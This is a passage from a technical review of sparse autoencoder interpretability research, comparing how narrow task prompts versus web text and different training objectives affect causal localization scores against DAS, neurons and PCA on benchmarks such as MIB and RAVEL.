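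Narrow data can make feature splitting worse if the dictionary's width stays the same. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), broad concepts fragment when the dictionary is large relative to the intrinsic dimensionality of the activations, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary. A latent for punctuation, for example, may split into latents for commas, periods and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general. Prompts from two templates vary in far fewer ways than web text, so a dictionary sized for web text may be too large for them.

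The main task dictionaries also had far less training data, with about 20 prompts per latent compared with about 30,000 activations per latent for the web-text dictionaries. Repeating the prompts thousands of times doesn't add new ones. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which a dictionary of unlimited width gives every data point its own latent.

### One latent for every combination

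In the name task, that limit would be the extreme dictionary described earlier. It would have one latent for each of the $216\times215\times2=92{,}880$ combinations of indirect object, subject and order, and only one latent would fire on each prompt.

With enough latents, the L1 loss is lower for this dictionary than for the one researchers want. Suppose the three attribute vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, and $\lambda=1$. By the earlier formula, three separate latents leave a loss of 0.75 each, or 2.25 in total. A single latent pointing along the sum, which has length $\sqrt3\approx1.73$, leaves a loss of $1.73-0.25=1.48$. Merging the attributes also lowers L0, so both usual measures of a good dictionary improve.

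To change Mary to Kate, the edit removes the latent for Mary, John and "indirect object first" and adds the latent for Kate, John and the same order. The model then answers Kate, and the edit looks perfect because the counterfactual prompt already contained John and the same order. If the source prompt instead has Kate, Bill and the other order, exchanging the one active latent transfers all three values. This is the same as replacing the whole activation, so the cause score is high and the isolation score is near zero.

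The latents would score poorly on a test of interpretability. The latent for Mary, John and one order of the names fires only when Mary is the indirect object, so its precision is perfect. But it covers only one of the 430 combinations in which Mary is the indirect object, so its $F_1$ is about 0.005.

None of the dictionaries that Makelov and colleagues trained was wide enough to give each combination its own latent, and 20,000 prompts can include at most 22% of the combinations. A separate latent for each item is more plausible for cities, because the RAVEL dictionary for Llama 2 7B had more than enough latents to cover every training city.

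### How much text a dictionary needs

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how small a training set can be. They trained four types of dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, Pythia 160M and Qwen3 8B on activations from FineWeb, a collection of web text. They compared training sets of 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference of 500 million, using the same tests as SAEBench.

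A ReLU dictionary with 16,384 latents preserved much of Gemma's behaviour even when trained on the least data. When its reconstructions replaced Gemma's activations, Gemma kept 99.3% of its predictive performance with a dictionary trained on 5 million tokens and 99.5% with one trained on 500 million. The RAVEL score was 65.7 with the least training data and 64.1 with the most, and it didn't rise steadily in between. The dictionary had about 1,300 latents active at a time, which makes good reconstruction easy.

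To compare individual latents, Ghosh and colleagues paired each latent in a smaller-budget dictionary with one in the reference, choosing the pairs that maximised total cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both similarities exceeded 0.7.

| Tokens | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: shared | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: shared |
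|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% | 83.5% | 28.9% |

BatchTopK is a variant of top-k that applies the limit on active latents to a batch as a whole. On Gemma 2 2B at 5 million tokens, most BatchTopK latents had a recognisable counterpart in the reference, but hardly any pointed in the same direction as their counterpart.

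Some details of the study make the table hard to interpret. The paper says that each selected activation is used once and that the number of training steps is the same for every budget, and it's unclear how both can be true. If smaller budgets meant fewer steps, shorter training would account for some of the mismatch. On the other hand, two of the paper's three example pairs have the same index in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs started from the same random weights. Independent runs would probably agree less.

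The choice of activations mattered as well as their number. Ghosh and colleagues compared random samples with samples chosen to be as far apart as possible. The spread-out samples often gave latents that were easier to explain but generally gave worse reconstruction and lower RAVEL scores. At 5 million tokens, the spread-out activations had norms about 29% larger on average than those in the full stream, so the dictionary learned from an unusual part of the data.

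A wide dictionary may also leave latents unused. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), the amount of data needed before 90% of latents were active depended on the dictionary's width. Dictionaries with fewer active latents took much longer, and some never reached 90%. The amounts may differ for language models.

A task with 3,000 prompts of 20 tokens supplies 60,000 activations, about 1% of the smallest budget in the study. If the variable is present at only one position in each prompt, the number falls to 3,000. Templated prompts need less data because there is less to learn, but with 216 names, each name would still be the indirect object in only about 14 prompts. Ghosh and colleagues sampled only general web text, so their study doesn't show where the threshold lies for a narrow task.

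### Different seeds, different latents

Even with billions of training tokens, the latents a dictionary learns depend on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries on the same text in the same order and changed only those weights. By the same definition of a shared latent, two dictionaries for Pythia 160M, with 32,768 latents each and 8 billion training tokens, shared 42% of their latents. Dictionaries with 131,000 latents, trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's latents appeared in no other run.

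Latents shared across runs were easier to explain on average, but many that appeared in only one run also had good explanations, so an interpretable latent may be missing from the next run. The rarest latents were the least likely to recur, so making a variable more common in the training data might help. However, many latents that fired often also appeared in only one run.

Agreement fell as dictionaries got wider and used more active latents, and rose with longer training. Dictionaries with an L1 penalty agreed more than top-k dictionaries, even at the same sparsity. A task dictionary with 1,024 latents might therefore be more stable than these wide ones, though its small training set could cancel the advantage.

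Reconstruction alone doesn't determine a dictionary's directions, because different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations almost equally well. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an analysis in which the best possible autoencoder recovers the true features only under strict conditions on their sparsity. Narrow data make the task's features less sparse, since each order of the names occurs in about half the prompts.

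*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reduces this freedom by requiring the dot product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions to be exactly 1. This almost eliminated dead latents on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M, and on Gemma two runs produced more similar dictionaries. The dictionaries were trained on 50 million tokens of the Pile, so the results don't show how the constraint would work with a few thousand prompts.

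Together, these results mean that a dictionary trained on a small task might still pass an interchange test, but one training run can't establish that a particular latent belongs to the model. Ghosh and colleagues cite a study in which the unstable latents clustered in subspaces that recurred across runs. A recurring subspace may be enough for causal localization, because an interchange can use several latents together. Small dictionaries take little compute to train, so researchers can check whether their results recur by repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of latents, with several seeds and on different halves of the prompts.

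### Transfer outside the training data

Narrow training also costs some accuracy on other text, as the comparison of the chat and Pile dictionaries for Qwen showed.

Detecting one concept in several settings is a harder test of transfer. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for latents that indicate whether a model can answer a question. They used general Gemma Scope dictionaries with 131,000 latents at layers 20 and 31 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2, and used narrow data only to choose the latents.

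They chose them with 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions that the passage may or may not answer. For each latent, they fitted a one-variable classifier to its strength at the last token and kept the latents that predicted best. The comparison was a linear probe on the whole activation, trained on the same examples. They then tested both on four other sets:

- IDK, which has short passages and questions in the style of SQuAD
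- BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a passage
- equations that are solvable or contain an unknown variable
- questions about the age of a person who is either a celebrity or unknown

At layer 31, the best latents reached about 80% accuracy on SQuAD, and the probe reached about 90%. Several latents and the probe also did well on the equations. A few latents matched the probe on IDK, and a few did fairly well on the celebrity questions, where the probe did badly. The latents did badly on BoolQ. Results at layer 20 were generally worse.

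Classifiers that used more latents were more accurate on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single latent on other datasets. When Heindrich and colleagues chose latents with BoolQ instead, transfer was often considerably worse. The unanswerable questions in that set were all made by pairing a passage with a question from a similar example, so the data covered only one way for a question to be unanswerable.

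Layer 20 did have good latents for BoolQ, the equations and the celebrities, but the search on SQuAD had not picked them, so much of the failure came from selection. A dictionary trained only on SQuAD might never have learned those latents, so narrow training could cause further failures that better selection can't fix. The study tested only detection, not whether exchanging the latents would change the model's answers.

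### Possible remedies

A narrower dictionary has fewer spare latents. Makelov and colleagues tested this in the toy model with two groups, where an autoencoder with only two latents learned the ideal solution for penalties between about 1 and 3. In the real head, cutting the width from 8,192 to 1,024 didn't fix occlusion, since the smaller dictionaries found slightly fewer names in both roles. They don't report how the width affected the splitting of the order. Reducing the width can also lose concepts. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a finding that about a third of the latents in a dictionary of twice the width represent concepts the smaller dictionary lacks.

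Stricter sparsity has the best evidence on a real task. The top-k dictionaries that nearly matched the averaged vectors for the name prompts had only three active latents, and raising the L1 penalty from 0.2 to 1.0 more than doubled the indirect objects found at a width of 1,024. But the toy dictionary with 1,000 latents won at every penalty, and stricter sparsity favours merged latents in a wide enough dictionary, so it needs to be combined with a limit on width. Top-k dictionaries also agree less from run to run, so their latents may be less reproducible even though they gave the best control.

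Mixing general text back in would give spare latents something else to represent. If task prompts make up a tenth of the training activations, splitting a task latent reduces the average loss by only a tenth as much, so spare latents are more likely to represent general text instead. The benefit of learning the latents researchers want shrinks by the same factor, so too much general text brings back the original problem of rarity. Makelov and colleagues trained on either task prompts or OpenWebText and don't describe training on a mixture. The closest tests are the experiments that added text about biological weapons or harmful requests, but they measured only detection.

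The evidence for adding a second dictionary to a general one, as in the boosting method, covers only reconstruction and interpretability. The second dictionary is also trained on narrow text, so it can over-split that text in the same way.

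## Whether the data matter as much as the training objective

Narrow data have costs, so the case for them depends on how much they improve a dictionary. A strong version of that case holds that, for causal localization, changing the training data moves the score as much as changing the training objective does. Write $S(D,O)$ for the average of cause and isolation that a dictionary reaches after training on data $D$ with objective $O$. The claim is then that these two differences are about equal:

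$$S(\text{task},\text{L1})-S(\text{web},\text{L1})\qquad\text{and}\qquad S(\text{web},\text{top-}k)-S(\text{web},\text{L1}).$$

Comparing the effect of the data with that of the training objective requires three dictionaries. A fourth, trained on task prompts with top-k, is needed to test whether the two changes reinforce each other. The scores below for all four are invented.

| Training data (invented scores) | L1 | Top-k |
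|---|---|---|
| Web text | 55 | 65 |
| Task prompts | 65 | 90 |

Changing either the training text or the objective adds 10 points to the top-left score, so the claim holds. Once the objective is top-k, changing the text adds 25 points. Without the score for the top-k dictionary trained on web text, the other three scores would suggest that changing the text adds 10 points and changing the objective adds 25, so the objective would look more than twice as important.

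Changes to the training objective can be very different in kind. An autoencoder that uses top-k instead of an L1 penalty still learns only to reconstruct activations. DAS learns from the model's answers after activations are exchanged between inputs. Web text supplies no expected answers, so DAS can't be trained on it, and any comparison between a web-text dictionary and DAS changes both the data and the objective.

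### What a fair test would keep equal

The four dictionaries should have the same width, unlike those of Makelov and colleagues, whose web-text dictionaries had eight times as many latents as their task dictionaries. Equal sparsity is harder to arrange, because the same L1 penalty gives a different L0 on different text. Researchers would have to train each L1 dictionary with several penalties, measure L0 on the task's prompts, and compare the scores of dictionaries with matching L0.

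A comparison of task prompts and web text can match the number of distinct activations or the number of training steps, and neither choice is the single right one. A set of 20,000 prompts gives 20,000 activations at one location, while web text can supply hundreds of millions. Limiting the web text to 20,000 activations would severely weaken its dictionary, but repeating the prompts to match the number of training steps adds no new examples to the task data. It makes sense to run both comparisons. If task prompts work better only when both dictionaries train on 20,000 activations, their advantage is that they need less data.

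All four dictionaries also need the same method for choosing latents, preferably a mask trained on the same pairs, along with the same amount of tuning and several random seeds. The test prompts should contain names and wordings that the task dictionaries haven't seen, because a dictionary trained on one format could fail on another. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) used multiple-choice questions labelled with capital letters to train a subspace that controls which option Gemma 2 2B picks. It worked on every test pair when both questions used lowercase letters. When the edited question used digits, the answer changed as intended on only 45–49% of pairs, although Gemma answers 95% of such questions correctly without an edit.

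### Which combinations researchers have tried

Most studies varied the data or the objective, and few tested their dictionaries by changing a variable's value.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What they kept the same | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makelov and colleagues | Text, with L1 only; activation rule, on task prompts only | Model and task | Editing names |
| Huang and colleagues | Type of entity | Model and objective | Exchange on RAVEL |
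| Chaudhary and Geiger | Training method and maker | Model, general text | Exchange on cities |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Training method, width, L0 | Text | Exchange on RAVEL, among others |
| Refusal study on Qwen 1.5 | Text; base or chat model | Objective, width, token count | Rebuilding a direction, steering |
| Smith and colleagues | Text | Model | Detecting harmful requests |
| O'Neill and colleagues | Text | Model, activation rule | Reconstruction, interpretability |
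| Joshi and colleagues | Differences or single activations | Model and concepts | Correlation, steering |
| Kumar | Difference dictionary or crosscoder | Text and pair of models | Detecting a trigger |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Amount of web text; training method | Kind of text | Exchange on RAVEL, among others |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Frequency of features; training method | Number of features and latents | Matching known directions |

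Only Korznikov and colleagues tested each training objective on each kind of data, and they used artificial activations. Making every feature equally frequent let plain top-k recover almost all of the true directions, while the other three methods still recovered very few. If real activations behave like this, how much the data matter depends on the training objective, and vice versa.

The next table shows where researchers have tried to set a variable to a chosen new value. It excludes steering and turning off latents, which are the only interventions used in the studies of domain and difference dictionaries.

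| Training data | L1 penalty | Top-k, gated or another newer rule |
|---|---|---|
| General text | GPT-2 Small (names, cities), Gemma 2 2B (RAVEL) | GPT-2 Small (cities), Gemma 2 2B (RAVEL), TinyStories model |
| Domain text | Empty | Empty |
| Sentences about entities | Llama 2 7B (RAVEL) | Empty |
| Task prompts | GPT-2 Small (names, years) | GPT-2 Small (names) |
| Differences between paired inputs | Empty | Empty |

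The name task has the most complete comparison, missing only a top-k or gated dictionary trained on web text. OpenAI's top-k dictionary for GPT-2 Small isn't a substitute because it describes whole layers, while the name experiments edit individual attention heads.

None of the 2025 or 2026 studies in the first table includes the missing dictionary, though another group may have trained one. Mueller and colleagues included the name task for GPT-2 Small in their 2025 benchmark but did not run a dictionary on it.

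### Dictionaries, neurons and DAS in the MIB benchmark

The benchmark still offers the broadest comparison of dictionaries with DAS on causal variables. Its five tasks are the names, two-digit addition, RAVEL's cities, and two sets of multiple-choice questions. One set has questions about an object's colour, which is stated just before the question. The other has school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge.

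In the multiple-choice tasks, the causal model first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. Suppose the base question labels its options A to D and the second is right, while the source question labels them P to S and the fourth is right. Copying only the position from the source should make the model answer D, the base question's label for the fourth option, while copying only the letter should make it answer S. A method that copies everything from the source makes the model answer S in both cases, so it fails on the position.

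Mueller and colleagues used public, general-purpose dictionaries from 2024, Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 2B and Llama Scope for Llama 3.1 8B. Both are older than the benchmark and were not trained for its tasks. Mueller and colleagues selected latents with a mask trained on the same pairs as DAS. At each layer, they tried a few token positions and kept the best one. The scores below are percentages averaged over layers, with Gemma first and Llama second. For the last column, Muratore and Mathis swapped a random subspace of the same size as the DAS subspace.

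| Task and variable | DAS | Raw neurons | Dictionary | Whole activation | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, position | 76, 74 | 63, 69 | 54, 55 | 43, 47 | 33, 33 |
| Science questions, letter | 88, 88 | 82, 85 | 70, 74 | 63, 68 | 18, 17 |
| Colour questions, position | 77, 77 | 63, 66 | 51, 58 | 44, 46 | 33, 33 |
| Colour questions, letter | 95, 94 | 84, 86 | 73, 80 | 61, 77 | 19, 16 |
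| Addition, carry | 31, 54 | 33, 47 | 32, 38 | 29, 35 | 26, 26 |
| City, continent | 75, 75 | 66, 68 | 64, 64 | 48, 53 | 61, 62 |
| City, country | 57, 58 | 53, 53 | 49, 50 | 49, 47 | 50, 51 |
| City, language | 62, 63 | 54, 58 | 53, 55 | 45, 47 | 55, 56 |

Raw neurons beat the dictionary in all 16 comparisons, by 1 to 14 points. DAS beat it by 14 to 26 points on multiple choice and by 8 to 11 on cities. The gap with DAS understates how poorly the dictionaries did on cities, since for country and language they scored slightly below a random subspace in both models. Half of the city prompts ask about an attribute other than the edited one, so an edit that does nothing gets at least half of the answers right.

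The benchmark doesn't show how much of the gap between DAS and the dictionaries comes from the objective, because DAS learned its directions from the task's own prompts (about 30,000 examples for cities), while the dictionaries learned theirs from general text. The mask could only choose among the dictionaries' existing directions.

One unsupervised method in the benchmark, principal component analysis, did learn from the task's activations. Mueller and colleagues chose among its components with the same kind of mask. It scored 8 to 17 points higher than the dictionaries on the science questions. On the colour questions it scored far lower on the letter variable, and the researchers suspect that about 100 examples were too few to find good components. At the best layer, however, it equalled or beat the dictionary on every multiple-choice variable. On cities it scored one to three points lower.

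Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, got a similar result for Gemma 2 2B with colour questions they generated themselves. A mask over principal components averaged 86%, a mask over dictionary latents 76%, and DAS 90%. So a method that finds its directions without seeing expected answers can come close to DAS when it learns from the right activations. But principal components differ from a dictionary in both objective and data, and they gave no advantage on cities, so we can't infer from this what a sparse dictionary would gain from the same activations.

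Chang and colleagues' results for neurons also differ from the benchmark's. Their dictionary scored 80% on the answer's letter, against 66% for raw neurons, but neurons scored higher on its position, with 79% against 71%. In the benchmark, neurons scored higher on both, even at the best layer. The two tests differ in their questions, their training pairs and how the researchers chose the layer, and such details can evidently reverse a gap of 10 points or more.

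### Changing the method on fixed data

The 2025 shared task built on this benchmark shows how much a change of method can move scores when the data stay the same. Only one team entered the part on causal variables, and it added non-linear steps to DAS during training. It submitted one method that passes the activation through a small two-layer network and another that uses only the tanh function, which squeezes each number into the range −1 to 1.

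The gains were largest on cities in Llama 3.1 8B, where the tanh version scored 84 for continent, 70 for country and 72 for language. These scores are 9 to 12 points above those of DAS, which beat the dictionary by about as much. On the colour questions, neither method gained more than 4 points, and on the carry the tanh version scored a point below DAS. Arad and colleagues report that the larger network did about as well as tanh alone.

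These numbers come only from supervised methods, but they give a rough idea of how large an effect to look for. If better data improved a dictionary by 10 points on cities, that would match the gain from a good change to DAS, but the dictionary would still be slightly below or about level with ordinary DAS.

### Random pairs against curated pairs

Muratore and Mathis varied the data and the training target separately, but for a DAS-like subspace. In their method, the researcher lists the possible answers and gives a rule for how an exchange between two questions should change the answer. When the variable is the position of the right option, the list is the question's own four labels, and the rule is that the base question should take on the source question's position.

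1. Run the frozen model on both questions and record the probability it gives to each option, by position.
2. Exchange the subspace, as in DAS.
3. Adjust the subspace so that the edited model's probabilities over the base question's options match the probabilities from the source question.

If the model assigns 80% probability to the source's fourth option, the target assigns 80% to the base's fourth option, whatever its label, so no one has to supply the correct answer.

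The main experiment used the colour questions and layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. Muratore and Mathis trained the subspace towards either the model's own probabilities or the expected answer, and varied how they paired each base question with a source. They measured interchange accuracy, averaged over three seeds.

| Where each source question came from | Model's own probabilities | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
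| The benchmark's curated pairs | 89.9 | 91.4 |
| The same sources, shuffled among the base questions | 89.9 | 90.1 |
| The 108 base questions themselves, paired at random | 84.2 | Below 84.2 |
| All 383 eligible questions, paired at random | 90.8 | No score given |

The test set has 122 pairs, so each pair accounts for 0.8 points, and most of these differences are one or two pairs. The third row is the exception. Shuffling the curated sources made almost no difference, but replacing them with a smaller pool lowered the score by more than 5 points. Drawing from all 383 questions recovered the whole loss. The curated list therefore helped mainly by supplying more distinct source questions, and the matching of sources to bases mattered little.

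In a second comparison, they retrained DAS with the same number of updates and training examples as their own method. The two performed about equally. DAS scored 91.7 with curated pairs, and three versions of their method scored between 89.0 and 92.0 with random pairs.

This experiment trained no dictionary, so it fills no cell of the grid. Its finding about random pairs probably doesn't carry over to difference dictionaries, because a difference dictionary has to reconstruct everything that differs between the two questions, and with random pairs most of that is context. A subspace trained on the model's answers doesn't have to represent differences unrelated to those answers.

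The finding about variety is more likely to generalize. The 5-point loss from cutting the source pool to 108 questions fits the other evidence that narrow sets contain too few distinct activations. But the experiment tested only four values of one variable, at one layer of one model.

### Choosing the data as a form of supervision

Researchers who pick a dictionary's training text influence which features it learns, so a gain from narrow data could come from a form of supervision. How serious this is depends on what they must already know to pick the text.

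Choosing a domain only requires knowing what the variable is about. The researchers who studied refusal in Qwen needed to suspect that it has to do with requests in conversations, and could then use existing chat logs. Choosing prompts for a task requires more knowledge. For the name task, Makelov and colleagues decided what would vary and what would stay fixed. Their top-k dictionaries worked well for editing with three active latents, a number they took from the known answer. Building pairs that differ in one variable requires still more knowledge, because someone must know the variable and how to change it without changing the others. For cities, this means knowing each city's country, language and continent.

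DAS requires input pairs and the answer that each exchange of activations should produce. Researchers usually get these answers by running a causal model that they wrote before studying the network. Writing this model commits them to one account of the task, and they can't write one for tasks that no short algorithm solves. DAS also needs far more supervision than choosing a corpus, which a team does once, because every training pair has its own expected answer.

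The method by Muratore and Mathis falls between the two. For multiple-choice questions, it needs neither the right answers nor an explanation of how the model finds them. But for the carry, listing the possible answers requires working out the sum with and without the carry, which amounts to solving the task.

Taking the training targets from the model can also help. On science questions, the researchers swapped in the position from source questions that Gemma had answered wrongly. The edited model gave the source's wrong answer in 86% of cases after training on Gemma's own probabilities, and in 72% after training on correct answers. On cities, the expected answers were useful. When Gemma chose the continent from a list that mixed countries, continents and languages, its top choice was right on only 44% of prompts, and the method scored 3 to 11 points below DAS across the two models.

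The objection is stronger than these differences suggest when the goal is to localize a known variable. To test a dictionary, researchers need to choose latents, and the most reliable way is to train a mask on pairs with expected answers. A team with these labels could train DAS directly, so training a dictionary on narrow data saves no labels and adds the work of choosing the text.

The objection is weaker when one dictionary can be used for many variables. DAS needs a new subspace for every variable, while a dictionary trained once on city sentences could be searched for attributes that nobody had listed. But narrower training text leaves less to discover. If the training pairs differ only in country, even a simple average of the differences may give a direction for country, and a latent for country reveals little beyond what the researchers built into the pairs.

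Hand-picking the training data is a form of supervision, but a successful interchange is still meaningful. The training text influences which directions the dictionary learns, while the test measures whether exchanging them between inputs changes the model's answer. If exchanging a direction learned from hand-picked data changes the model's answer about the country for new cities but not its answer about the continent, the direction has passed the same test as a DAS subspace.

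### Test pairs that should and shouldn't change the answer

A comparison of data and objectives can mislead if it reports only one score. Chang and colleagues point out that earlier work, including the benchmark, mixed pairs in which the exchange should change the variable with pairs in which it should not. A method that finds nothing can score perfectly on the second kind, so a test set with many such pairs makes it look good. They score the two kinds separately and average the results with equal weight, as RAVEL does with its cause and isolation scores.

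The name task is an extreme case. One of its two variables is the identity of the repeated name. Exchanging it should affect how strongly GPT-2 Small prefers the right answer, but not change the answer itself. For this variable, Muratore and Mathis measured interchange accuracy of 100% with no edit, 99.4% with a random subspace and 98.8% with DAS. For the other variable, the position of the repeated name, the answer should change, and the same three scored 33%, 41% and 79%. Because accuracy on the first variable can't distinguish a good method from one that does nothing, Mueller and colleagues score this task by the error in the logit difference.

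Averages can also hide why a method succeeds. For addition, Mueller and colleagues combined pairs in which the carry flips with pairs of random sums. In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, swapping either the whole activation or the DAS subspace seemed to transfer the carry on the first kind of pair but failed on the random sums. The researchers think the swapped part holds the answer's tens digit, which always changes with the carry in the first kind of pair. Llama's DAS score of 54 averages over both kinds, so readers can't tell from it that the subspace probably carries the wrong variable.
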